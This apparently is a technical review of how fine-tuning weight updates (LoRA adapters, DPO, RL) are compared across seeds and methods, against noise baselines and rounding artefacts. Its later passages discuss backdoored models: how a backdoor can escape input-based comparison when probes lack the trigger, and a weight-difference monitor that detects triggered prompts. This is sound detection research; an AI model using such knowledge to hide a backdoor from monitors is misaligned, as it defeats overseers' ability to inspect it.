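Full fine-tuning would move the matrix along −G. LoRA moves it along −G·AᵀA, which is the same gradient restricted to the span of r random input directions. When the input has many more entries than A has rows, the random rows are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so AᵀA is close to a multiple of a projection P onto the subspace they span. Because B is zero at this point, G doesn't depend on A. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) notes that with Gaussian starting values, the subspace is therefore uniformly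 random and unrelated to G.

A random projection keeps r of the d input dimensions and favours none of them, so its average is r/d times the identity matrix. For two seeds with projections P₁ and P₂, this gives

- an expected squared length of (r/d)‖G‖² for each update, and
- an expected dot product of (r/d)²‖G‖² between them.

Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives a cosine of about r/d, which is 0.0125 for r = 32 and d = 2,560. Each seed keeps about 1.25 percent of the gradient's squared length, and different seeds keep nearly unrelated parts.

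Two seeds can give orthogonal weight updates that still change the output in the same direction. Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs, let the negative gradient −G have the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and train with rank r = 1. A seed that draws A = (1, 0) gives an update proportional to the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). A seed that draws A = (0, 1) gives one proportional to the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 2). The cosine between the updates is 0, but both produce only multiples of (1, 2), and they map the input (1, 1) to the same multiple.

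Larger matrices behave similarly when one direction dominates the gradient, so that −G is close to uvᵀ. The update from every seed then has its output along u. For the input v, each update produces about r/d of the output that the full gradient would, and this amount varies between seeds by only about √(2/r) of its size, or 25 percent for r = 32. Two updates can therefore be almost perpendicular as matrices and still have much the same effect on the inputs that produced the gradient. If many directions of G are equally strong, updates from different seeds contain different mixtures of them, so their output directions differ as well.

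The derivation assumes a single step of plain gradient descent and the same gradient in both runs. It also treats AᵀA as an exact projection, but this barely affects the result, since the full calculation for Gaussian entries gives r/(r + d + 1), or 0.0123 here. AdamW's first step changes every entry of B by nearly the same amount, up or down. This changes the expected cosine somewhat, but the update stays inside the random input subspace.

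The same calculation applies when two training methods have different gradients, G and G′. If the runs start from different A matrices, the expected cosine between their updates is r/d times the cosine between G and G′. If they start from the same A, the cosine between the updates is roughly the cosine between the gradients.

### What changes when A learns

After the first step, B is no longer zero, so A receives the gradient cBᵀG and starts to pick up input directions from G. Runs with different seeds pick up these directions from the same gradient, so their input sides become more alike. Kawamoto and colleagues analyse this for very small steps with G held fixed. They prove that at any later time, every update has a positive component along −G, so the average between-seed cosine is positive, although individual pairs may have a negative cosine. The proof doesn't establish how large the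 average is.

When −G is exactly uvᵀ, the equations can be solved. The part of A along v grows by some factor g during training, the rest of A stays at its random starting values, and the expected between-seed cosine is approximately

g²r / (g²r + d).

For r = 32 and d = 2,560, the cosine is 0.012 at the start, 0.07 when g reaches 2.5 and 0.36 when g reaches 6.7. Even at g = 6.7, A has a cosine of 0.99 with its starting value, because the part along v was such a small share of A at the start. This may explain why *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* found that A hardly changes during training, even though between-seed cosines in other studies are well above r/d.

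### Six losses at one seed, one loss at two

Nikolich and colleagues had a larger model write four solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and a program checked the answers. They then trained rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices of Qwen3-4B with six losses, starting every adapter from the same random A. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the adapter to imitate all the solutions. The table compares the other losses with SFT.

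| Loss | Difference from SFT | Cosine with the SFT update |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | Uses only correct solutions | 0.977 |
| RIFT | Weights solutions by whether they are correct | 0.967 |
| Offline GRPO | Weights a solution by its score relative to others for the same problem | about 0.74 |
| DFT | Multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability | 0.572 |
| DPO | Learns to prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one | about 0.06 |

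Models trained with SFT or any of the first four losses in the table scored 87.3 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The DPO model scored 93.5 percent, but the original model already scored 94.0, so DPO seems to have avoided damaging the model rather than improved it. DPO also used a learning rate ten times smaller and about 1,800 pairs of solutions, while the others used about 75,000 single solutions. Its low cosine may come from these choices as much as from the loss.

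At this one seed, the input sides agreed better than the output sides. The strongest input directions had an average cosine of 0.99 to 1.00 for most pairs of losses and 0.94 for pairs with DFT. For pairs with DPO it was about 0.7, compared with 0.11 for the strongest output directions. Nikolich and colleagues conclude that adapters trained with any of the losses except DPO use nearly the same input subspace. But when adapters start from the same A and it hardly changes during training, their input subspaces are nearly the same whatever the loss.

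They then trained with each loss using two seeds and three learning rates. The between-seed cosines mentioned earlier come from these runs, and range from 0.07 at the lowest learning rate to 0.36 at the highest. Across seeds, the strongest output directions still had a cosine of 0.99, but the strongest input directions had a cosine of only 0.07. If one direction dominates each update, the cosine between updates should be about the product of these two, which is also 0.07. The two seeds nevertheless led to equivalent solutions, since the loss halfway between them was only 0.004 higher.

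Raising the learning rate tenfold also changed the direction of the update, giving it a cosine of about 0.55 with the original, and made it about three times as long. The between-seed cosine rose from 0.07 to 0.36, which fits the calculation above if larger steps let A learn more, although real gradients change during training and have more than one direction.

The cosine of 0.977 between SFT and RFT is therefore evidence that the two losses produce similar gradients. DPO shows that a shared start doesn't create agreement by itself, and so does a version of GRPO that trained on the model's own new solutions, which had a cosine of only 0.025 with SFT despite using the same seed. But 0.977 doesn't show that the two losses lead to one particular set of weights, because even SFT alone reaches different weights when the seed changes. Two laboratories using different seeds, one training with SFT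 and the other with RFT, would probably find a cosine below 0.4 and might wrongly conclude that the methods differ.

A fair test would compare the difference between SFT at one seed and RFT at another with the difference between two SFT runs at those same seeds. Khan and colleagues compared Laya's recipes in this way.

### Agreement that grows through the network

Ying and colleagues followed the disagreement between seeds from the weights to the predictions. They compared all 105 pairs of their 15 rank-16 adapters, measuring how each adapter changed the model's activations on real films:

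| What they compared | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|
| Weight differences | 0.026 |
| Change in one adapted module's output | 0.151 |
| Change in activations after one layer | 0.355 |
| After 16 layers | 0.595 |
| At layer 32, which feeds the predictions | 0.860 |
| Changes in the predicted brain activity | 0.934 |

These updates were substantial, since the largest singular value of each was 0.6 to 0.8 times that of the matrix it changed.

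The step from 0.026 to 0.151 makes sense if real inputs lie mostly along directions that also shaped the gradient. The later rise is harder to explain. If each layer added its own independent error and the errors averaged out, agreement should have reached 0.82 to 0.87 by layer 8, but it was only 0.43 to 0.54.

LoRA updates from different seeds can overlap substantially in direction, so Ying and colleagues' claim that they are perpendicular regardless of what they compute is too strong as a general rule. Kawamoto and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for seven versions of CLIP on eight image tasks, with three seeds each. Adapters for the same model and task had an average cosine of 0.424 across seeds, compared with about 0.0003 for random updates of the same rank and size. The average is also far above the ratio r/d, which is about 0.02 for these models, so training had moved the adapters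 far from their random start.

### One adapter per document

A cosine close to r/d can also contain information about the training data. Pulici and colleagues trained a separate, independently initialized rank-8 adapter of Llama-3.1-8B on each of 150 Wikipedia articles. The average cosine between two adapters was 0.0066, and all 11,175 pairs fell between 0.004 and 0.013. Random updates of the same shapes would have a cosine of zero, give or take 0.00002. A more useful baseline is r/d, which averages 0.0018 over the trained matrices, because two adapters with identical gradients would have about that cosine if A stayed at its starting values. The measured average is nearly four times as high, which suggests that the A matrices had moved towards some of the same input directions.

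The small differences between pairs followed the subject matter. Distances between adapters had a rank correlation of 0.242 with distances between the articles' meanings, as measured by a separate language model. On average, 71 percent of an adapter's six nearest neighbours came from the same field, such as law or biology, compared with 16 percent by chance. In another test, each adapter trained on one article's text and another article's questions. The distances then correlated with the text (0.217) but barely with the questions (0.033).

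The link may be too weak to find useful adapters. For each of 30 further articles, Pulici and colleagues picked the adapter closest to the article's own from a set of 120. In 26 cases, the chosen adapter came from the article's field. But when the model had to fill in facts from the article without seeing it, the chosen adapter scored only 0.020 higher than a random one, with a 95 percent interval from −0.038 to 0.075. The top of that interval is close to the 0.091 advantage of the article's own adapter over a random one, so the test could have missed a fairly large benefit. Each article had only one adapter per training condition, so it is unknown how similar two adapters for the same article would be, and how much of the 0.0066 comes from training on encyclopedia articles in general.

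### Making adapters comparable

The simplest remedy is to start all runs from the same A, or to freeze it. With a shared frozen A, adapters add up exactly, because B₁A + B₂A = (B₁ + B₂)A. Freezing A may reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026) used rank-2 adapters to teach a small Llama model to rewrite names in a fixed format. Accuracy was 77 to 78 percent with A frozen and 58 to 65 percent with B frozen. An ordinary LoRA adapter of about the same size as those with B frozen reached 80 percent. Freezing a random A also worked better than freezing B, though the advantage usually narrowed above rank 8.

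When runs share the same random A, the gradient reaches every run through the same few directions, so the effects of that random choice recur each time and look like part of the repeatable component. Earlier researchers had attributed similarities between the A matrices of adapters for different tasks to shared knowledge, but *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* found that the similarity disappeared when the adapters started from different seeds. Du and colleagues likewise found near-random overlap between the A matrices of separately initialized adapters.

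Training can also impose similarity. In *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026), adapters trained separately on two sets of school mathematics problems had a cosine similarity near zero until a penalty pulled them into a common subspace, so their similarity after that partly reflects the penalty.

Averaging over different starting matrices avoids this problem but can take many runs. Under the signal-plus-noise model, the repeatable component makes up half of the average's squared length after 79 runs if the cosine between seeds is 0.0125, and after about 13 if it is 0.07.

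Comparing only output subspaces removes most of the disagreement caused by A and can work well, as the 0.99 result for SFT shows. But it leaves out which inputs trigger the change. In the two-by-two example, both updates produce outputs along (1, 2), so their output subspaces overlap completely, but for the input (1, −1) one returns (1, 2) and the other returns (−1, −2). An adapter that makes a model refuse harmful requests could have the same output direction as one that makes it refuse everything.

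Comparing what the updates do to real inputs takes the input side into account. Du and colleagues multiply each update by Σ^½, where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over the layer's inputs h. If two adapters receive the same inputs, the squared distance between their weighted updates is

‖(ΔW − ΔW′)Σ^½‖² = average of ‖(ΔW − ΔW′)h‖²,

the average squared difference between their effects. If every input in the example is (1, 1), the weighted updates are identical, although the unweighted ones are perpendicular.

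When Du and colleagues trained adapters from different random starts on a sentence-comparison task, the strongest input direction of the weighted updates stayed aligned, but the weaker directions agreed much less. Even random updates would align somewhat, because multiplying by Σ^½ gives more weight to the directions that are strongest in the inputs. However, the shared direction captured more of the effect of a held-out adapter than matched controls did. In GPT-2, adapters for the same task on different kinds of reviews were more alike than adapters for different tasks on the same kind of review.

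Like Park and Cho's task descriptors, this comparison depends on the chosen inputs. An adapter with a backdoor could look almost identical to a clean one if none of those inputs contains the trigger.

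## Telling an update apart from noise and from fine-tuning in general

Laya's updates were almost as similar across recipes as within a single recipe. Even a part of a weight difference that recurs with every seed may therefore come from fine-tuning in general rather than the particular recipe. Noise baselines and matched controls help researchers distinguish a recipe's specific effects from noise and from the general effects of fine-tuning.

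### The singular values of a random matrix

A random matrix has no preferred directions, but its singular values still differ from one another. Suppose a matrix has p rows and q columns, with p at least as large as q, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation s. If the matrix is large, nearly all its singular values lie between s(√p − √q) and s(√p + √q), a range that researchers call the bulk. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes how they spread out within it. If x is a squared singular value divided by s²p, the density of x is

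(p/q) · √((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) / (2πx), where x± = (1 ± √(q/p))².

For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 random matrix with s = 1/√1,000 has singular values from about 0 to 2. Their squares add up to about 1,000 and the largest square is 4, so the stable rank is 250, a quarter of the maximum. The stable rank of a p × q random matrix is about pq/(√p + √q)². As a fraction of the maximum rank, this is 0.25 for square matrices and 0.53 for the most elongated matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Altaf subtracted one random initialisation of that model from another and found that the stable ranks matched the formula to within about 0.01.

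A signal can be added to the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix as a second matrix with a single nonzero singular value θ. *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (Forner, Maloney and Rosenow, 2025) derives the largest singular value of the sum. If θ is 1 or less, the largest singular value stays at 2, the edge of the bulk, and the signal can't be detected from the spectrum. If θ is larger than 1, a single value separates from the bulk and sits at θ + 1/θ, which is 2.17 for θ = 1.5 and 3.33 for θ = 3. For a p by q noise matrix whose entries have standard deviation s, the threshold for θ is s(pq)^¼.

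At the threshold, the signal holds only 0.1 percent of the matrix's squared length. A very small change can therefore be visible in the spectrum if it is concentrated in one direction, while a much larger change can go undetected if it is spread across many. For example, a signal with strength 0.9 in each of 100 directions would hold 7.5 percent of the squared length, but none of it would separate from the noise. Forner and colleagues also found that a signal must be stronger to separate when many directions carry one. When the share of directions involved is small, the squared threshold rises with the cube root of that share.

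Singular values inside the bulk can still matter to a trained network. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) estimated the edge for pretrained attention matrices and deleted singular values on either side of it. Deleting everything above the edge in Mistral-7B cut accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 62.7 to 26.9 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. But deleting an equal number of randomly chosen values below the edge also hurt accuracy, which fell from 45.8 to 32.9 percent in LLaMA-2-7B. In LLaMA-3-8B, deleting such singular values from the value matrices alone reduced accuracy from 66.0 percent to the level of guessing. The law describes matrices with independent random entries, so noise could have produced a singular value below the edge but didn't necessarily do so.

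### Three ways to count directions

Researchers often summarise an update by its rank, meaning roughly how many directions it uses. Almost every fully fine-tuned update has full rank in the strict sense, so they use softer measures. If σ₁ is the largest singular value, three common ones are:

- the threshold count, the number of singular values that are at least 1 percent of σ₁;
- the entropy effective rank, exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values;
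- the stable rank, Σσᵢ²/σ₁².

All three equal k when a matrix has k equal singular values and the rest are zero. They can disagree widely about other spectra:

| Ten singular values | Threshold count | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One 10 and nine 1s | 10 | 5.7 | 1.09 |
| One 10 and nine 0.09s | 1 | 1.5 | 1.00 |

The spectrum in the second row has one strong direction and a tail of weak ones. The threshold count gives each weak direction the same weight as the strong one, while the tail barely affects the stable rank. The threshold count also depends heavily on its cutoff. In the third row, the tail drops below 0.1 and the count falls from 10 to 1, although the matrix hardly changes.

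The effective rank of noise also depends on the shape of the matrix. *Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) uses the effective rank of ΔW to measure how broadly fine-tuning changes image models, mainly ones for satellite data. The effective rank was higher in feed-forward layers than in attention layers for all 38 combinations of model and dataset. On three of the satellite benchmarks, it averaged 0.71 of the maximum in feed-forward layers and 0.60 in attention layers. But under the Marchenko-Pastur law, noise has an effective rank of 0.97 of the maximum in a matrix four times as long as it is wide, the usual shape in feed-forward layers, and only 0.81 in a square matrix. If all the attention matrices were square, both averages would be about 74 percent of their noise values, leaving no gap between the two kinds of layer. Comparing the same kind of layer in two models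 of the same design avoids this problem.

### Fine-tuning updates against noise

Altaf trained all the attention and feed-forward weights of two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: 10,000 instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled within each article. The optimizer settings were the same, and so was the number of training tokens for each model. Altaf then trained the instruction-tuned Qwen on preferences, as described below. For Qwen, the table gives each measure as a percentage of the maximum rank, averaged over 168 matrices, and the share of the squared length in the strongest direction.

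| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | Stable rank | Share in strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions | 97.3 | 81.6 | 9.7 | 4.2 |
| Update from Wikipedia | 97.2 | 81.0 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| Update from code | 97.5 | 81.7 | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| Update from shuffled words | 94.1 | 74.5 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Update from real preferences | 96.6 | 81.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Update from swapped preferences | 96.7 | 81.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
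| Pretrained weights | 97.6 | 84.6 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| Noise | 99.6 | 92.8 | 43.6 | 0.6 |

The instruction update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones that holds most of its squared length. The tail brings its threshold count to 97 percent, close to the 99.6 percent for noise, while the strong directions make its stable rank 4.5 times lower than that of noise. A single unusual direction doesn't explain the gap in stable rank, because removing the strongest direction from each still leaves the update at 12.6 percent and noise at 44.0 percent. The gap in the threshold count depends on the cutoff. The update's count is 2 percent below that of noise at the original cutoff, but 18 percent below when only values above 10 percent of the largest are counted.

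The pretrained weights are a stricter baseline than noise because they have structure too. On average, the updates are more concentrated than these weights, but in Qwen's down projections (the last matrix of each feed-forward layer) the two are equally concentrated.

The training data affects the spectrum in SmolLM2, although the values for instructions, Wikipedia and code were similar in Qwen. In SmolLM2, the stable rank was 2.0 percent for Wikipedia, 2.5 for instructions and 3.4 for code, and a second run with a new seed and data sample changed each value by at most 0.03 percentage points. But the instruction update lies between the other two, so even in SmolLM2 nothing in its spectrum identifies it as instruction tuning.

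Fine-tuning on shuffled words produced the most concentrated updates in both models. In SmolLM2, the stable rank was 39 times lower than for noise, and a single direction held 21 percent of the squared length. This is surprising because a model can learn little from text without word order beyond how often words occur. Qwen's average training loss was 5.4 on the shuffled text and 2.2 on normal Wikipedia text. Altaf tested whether the strongest directions simply make frequent tokens more likely. They partly do, but so do the strongest directions in the instruction and code updates, which are less concentrated, so the cause remains unknown. A low stable rank is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a narrow, well-defined skill.

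The general pattern also appears in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion weights. Their threshold counts were 91 to 99 percent of the maximum, while their stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than those of noise. The pattern is therefore common, but its cause can't be identified from these models because they differ in data, methods and amount of training at once.

### Same spectrum, different effect

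Some researchers measure the rank of the full weight matrix W before and after training, instead of the rank of the update. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that post-training hardly changed the effective rank of W and concluded that post-training is superficial. Altaf reproduced the measurement on Qwen3-0.6B, where post-training changed the effective rank by 0.13 percent. A random update of the same size changed it by only 0.50 percent, even though it ruined the base model's performance on math. The real update produces a working assistant that scores 64.5 percent on GSM8K.

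The effective rank of W changes so little because adding ΔW can't shift any singular value of W by more than the largest singular value of ΔW. When an update is small compared with the weights, the large singular values barely change, whatever the update does to the model. An almost constant effective rank therefore can't distinguish a superficial change from a deep or destructive one.

One of Altaf's random updates had the same singular values as the real update but random input and output directions. Every rank measure is therefore identical for the two, yet the random update reduced the base model's accuracy from 59.5 to 5.8 percent. Part of the drop came from long answers that hit the length limit, but even among finished answers, the randomly changed base models got only 7 to 8 percent right, compared with 63 percent for the unchanged model. The experiment covers only one model and one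 test, but it is enough to show that an update's singular values don't determine what it does.

Measures that use directions can help distinguish fine-tuning from noise. Turkoglu and colleagues compared the 32 strongest directions of each pretrained weight matrix with those after an update, and found that fine-tuning disturbed them far more than random updates of the same size did.

### Why beating noise is not enough

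A Gaussian matrix is the least structured baseline, so nearly any difference between trained networks will look structured compared with it. The difference between the mismatched OLMo 2 checkpoints had nearly the same stable rank as the real update because subtracting one trained matrix from an unrelated one leaves the structure of both in the result.

The size of the false difference is a better warning sign. Two unrelated sets of weights of equal length differ by about 1.41 times that length, while the real OLMo update was 9.8 percent as large as the weights. Size isn't conclusive, though, because long further training can also produce a large difference. The update that turned Qwen2.5-1.5B into a mathematics model was 1.56 times as large as the original weights.

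A high cosine can also leave doubt about which checkpoint is the parent. OLMo 2 had three versions of its last pretraining stage. The instruction-tuned model had a cosine of 0.995 with the version it came from and 0.991 with the other two. Subtracting one of the other two would give a difference with a plausible size and spectrum, but it would also include the difference between two pretraining runs.

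Two updates can even share directions without sharing content. For each pair of Qwen updates, Altaf measured the overlap between their 16 strongest output directions, and also their cosine:

| Pair of updates | Subspace overlap | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.189 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.080 |
| Code, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.083 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.006 |
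| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.004 |

The second seed in these runs also came with a new data sample. Updates from unrelated data all overlap by about 0.20, five times the overlap of random subspaces (about 0.04). This seems to reflect output directions that fine-tuning uses in general, but someone comparing only the instruction and code updates could mistake it for a sign that the two teach a model similar things. The cosines of these pairs are close to zero because the cosine also depends on signs, strengths and inputs.

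The useful baseline for an overlap is therefore the value for unrelated data. In Qwen, the overlap between runs with different seeds on the same kind of data is only 0.06 to 0.12 above this baseline. The difference is much larger in SmolLM2, where the overlap is 0.34 to 0.51 for the same kind of data and 0.12 to 0.13 for different kinds.

### Real preferences and swapped preferences

The best-matched control in Altaf's study is for preference training. Altaf trained the instruction-tuned Qwen with DPO on 10,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The control run used the same prompts and answers but swapped the two labels in a random half of the pairs, so the labels expressed no consistent preference. On about 190 held-out pairs, the model trained on real labels favoured the better answer 65 percent of the time, and a second run with another seed and data sample reached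 74 percent. The control favoured the better answer 51 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

Only the real runs had learned to tell better answers from worse ones, but their updates had nearly the same spectra as the control's, as the earlier table shows. The updates were also equally large. Subspace overlap didn't separate the real runs from the control either. The first real run overlapped by 0.28 with the second and by 0.27 with the control.

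Swapping a pair's labels reverses the direction in which the pair pushes the weights, at least at the start of training. This reversal affects the cosine but not the overlap. The cosine was 0.084 between the two real runs and 0.040 between the first real run and the control.

Altaf does not treat the gap between 0.084 and 0.040 as a measure of the preference signal alone. The two real runs shared only 16 percent of their pairs, while the control used every pair from the first run. There was also only one control run, on one model.

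A third cosine removes part of this problem. The second real run also shared 16 percent of its pairs with the control, and their cosine was 0.001. Shared pairs could still explain this contrast. If each pair pushed the weights equally strongly in its own unrelated direction, two real runs with 16 percent of their pairs in common would have a cosine of about 0.16, even if they had learned nothing general about good answers. With half of the shared labels swapped in one run, the pushes would cancel and the cosine would be about zero. Comparing real runs with no pairs in common would show whether any agreement remains. The Wikipedia runs suggest that some might, since their cosine was 0.080 although they shared only 1 percent of their data.

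### How rounding erases and imitates updates

Most developers store language models in bf16, a number format with eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers grows with their size. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, the gap is about 0.00012, so a weight must move by at least 0.00006 to round to a different value. With a learning rate of 0.000003, which is common in reinforcement learning, AdamW moves each weight by about 0.000003 per step. The weight would therefore need about 20 steps in the same direction to round to the next bf16 number.

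A training program that stores the weights only in bf16 rounds each of these small steps away, so a weight may never move. Many programs keep a more precise copy in fp32, where small steps add up, and round it to bf16 for computation. Altaf's first runs used bf16 alone, and 77 to 98 percent of the weights never changed. Rounding produced the differences measured in those runs. After a switch to fp32 weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

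Rounding errors can also be mistaken for structure. A true change of 0.00005 may appear as zero in the stored weights and one of 0.00007 as 0.00012, which adds a small, noise-like error to ΔW. In the released OLMo 2 models, the reinforcement learning update was 0.3 percent as large as the weights, and 52 percent of its entries were exactly zero. Its threshold count was 92 percent of the maximum, but only 3 percent of its singular values were larger than the largest one from simulated rounding errors. The simulated errors are probably too large for weights that barely move, but most of the directions in that count could still be artefacts of rounding.

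These effects are relevant to a popular claim, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged even when training can change all of them. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) repeated the count with a test designed for bf16. Between 36 and 92 percent of the weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent after most supervised fine-tuning runs. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning changes fewer bf16 weights, regardless of the algorithm.

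In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) examined single training steps to find out why. About 99 percent of the weights received a nonzero gradient, yet after rounding to bf16 about 99 percent had the same value as before the step. They attribute this to the low learning rates used in reinforcement learning, which becomes unstable with large steps. In their experiments, learning rates above about 0.000005 caused problems, so developers use rates at which most steps are too small to change the weights after rounding. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), who found that the sparsity disappears when training uses fp32 throughout.

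The stored models share most of their weights, so an update takes little data to transmit. But the number of unchanged weights doesn't show that reinforcement learning changes only a small subnetwork. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to run supervised fine-tuning at the same learning rate for the same number of steps, and measure both updates in fp32. Rounding could also affect which weights change. After rounding, a step of a given size is more likely to change a small weight than a large one, so the changes could be concentrated in small weights regardless of the training method.

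### The claim of a universal subspace

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, make a far broader claim about shared structure. They propose that networks with the same architecture converge to a common low-dimensional subspace, largely regardless of their starting weights, data or task. Their evidence comes from more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers, 177 GPT-2 models and 50 versions of LLaMA-3-8B. For each layer, their method works as follows:

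1. Stack the corresponding weight matrices of all the models.
2. Subtract an average.
3. Find the directions that account for most of the remaining variance.
4. Keep the leading directions, often 16, and describe each model by its coefficients along them.

A few directions accounted for most of the variance, far fewer than would be needed if each model had its own independent subspace. Rebuilding vision transformers from 16 directions lowered their average accuracy only from 94.4 to 94.1 percent. For models not used to find the directions, it fell from 91.3 to 87.8 percent.

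Most of these models share an ancestor, however. All the Mistral adapters have the same base model. Kaushik and colleagues list the vision transformers as fine-tuned from one checkpoint, and the LLaMA models are fine-tuned too. Suppose 500 models come from one base and each update is 10 percent as large as the base weights. The update then makes up about 1 percent of each model's squared length, and nearly all the rest is the same in every model. The fully fine-tuned collections would therefore look extremely similar even if their updates had nothing in common.

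Subtracting the average in step 2 does not solve this problem. The simplest version of the method subtracts only an average row or column, so the base model stays in the data and its strongest directions dominate the result. Another version works on rows and columns together and subtracts the average model, which is close to the base. But it adds this average back when it rebuilds a model, so even a useless subspace would produce a model close to the base. The rebuilt model would also keep its own first and last layers, which the method leaves out. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their theory, in which subtracting the average removes the base weights, doesn't fully match the algorithm. A more informative test would subtract the exact base from every model and check whether the updates share more directions than updates from unrelated data normally do.

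The Mistral adapters are better evidence in one respect, because LoRA's matrices don't contain the base weights. But the analysis treats A and B separately instead of using their product, so its result depends on how training happened to split the update between them, as Kaushik and colleagues note. The adapters have rank 16, and most of the variance lies in 16 or fewer directions. If all the adapters started from the same random A, its 16 rows alone could produce that pattern.

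A shared starting matrix probably isn't the whole explanation. Adapters rebuilt for new tasks scored 55.8 on a text-similarity measure when the directions came from 50 adapters and 72.3 when they came from 450, compared with 73.7 for the original adapters. If the shared matrix were all that mattered, 50 adapters should have been enough to find it. Rebuilding adapters from the leftover directions also worked much worse than using the leading ones, so the leading directions contain something useful.

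Independently trained networks are the real test of universality, but the evidence from them is narrower. Kaushik and colleagues derived directions from the weights of nine ResNet-50 image classifiers trained from different random weights. Rebuilding a classifier from the other models' directions lowered average accuracy from 81.0 to 77.9 percent when they kept 80 percent of the variance. But they compared only kernels, the small grids of weights that the network slides across an image. A 3 by 3 kernel has nine numbers, so the subspace has at most nine dimensions. Most of the convolution layers in a ResNet-50 have 1 by 1 kernels, which any nonzero basis reproduces exactly. The result suggests that trained kernels tend to contain similar spatial patterns, such as smooth gradients. It doesn't show whether the networks connect their thousands of units in similar ways, because each kernel keeps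 its own coefficients.

Kaushik and colleagues also analysed 20 networks, each trained from scratch to generate one three-dimensional shape. The rebuilt networks stayed fairly close to the originals, but the rebuilding kept 95 percent of the variance and used directions computed partly from the network being rebuilt.

Two updates in a shared subspace can be perpendicular or exact opposites. The subspace can still be useful for storing many related models or for training new ones with fewer parameters. A vision transformer restricted to such a subspace reached 90.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 by training about 10,000 parameters, compared with 92.8 percent for training all 86 million.

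## Reading behaviour from weight differences

A researcher who has the correct base model and an update well above noise still has to work out what the update does. Some methods monitor the update's strongest directions while the model runs, some translate those directions into words, and some train extra weights or a separate network to interpret the update. Each method works on at least some of the test models its developers built, but it is less clear whether these methods detect the behaviour that training added or only the text used in training.

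### Monitoring the strongest directions

The method of Zhong and Raghunathan needs the weights of both models and a stream of ordinary prompts, but no examples of the behaviour it is looking for. It uses the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix. Inputs that match one of ΔW's strong input directions v make the fine-tuned model write along the corresponding output direction u. The method works as follows:

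1. Subtract the base model's matrices from the fine-tuned model's.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions u of each matrix, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary text and record the lowest and highest cosine between each u and the activations at any token.
4. Flag a new prompt if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

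The false alarm rate falls as the method processes more prompts. If ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the chance that the newest of n prompts falls above or below the earlier range along one direction is 2/n. With t ranges, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model, the method tracks 2,320 ranges. It skips the last three layers and keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's text. After 45,000 prompts, the bound is about 10 percent. The measured rates were below 1 percent, partly because the method allows a small margin around each range.

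Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, some trained with LoRA, some with full fine-tuning and some with reinforcement learning on corrupted human feedback. The detection rates of 93 to 100 percent given earlier hold for eight of the nine. For the ninth, the method flagged only 67 percent of answers to prompts containing a trigger. They attribute the lower rate to that model's triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in ordinary prompts. But when they trained a similar model with rare words as triggers, the rate rose only to 70 percent, so common triggers can't be the whole explanation.

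The directions of the weight difference are more informative than the size of the change in activations. On the five models trained with reinforcement learning, a monitor using these directions caught 99 to 100 percent of triggered prompts, while a simpler one that measured only how far activations had moved from those of the base model caught between 12 and 97 percent. Subtracting the base model's weights also makes detection more reliable. A monitor using the strongest directions of the fine-tuned weights, without this subtraction, gave perfect detection on two of the five models, but on another it flagged triggered prompts no more often than ordinary ones.

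The method also flagged questions about topics that developers had trained models to forget. It caught 91 percent of such questions for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, but only 36 percent for one trained to forget hazardous biology and computer security.

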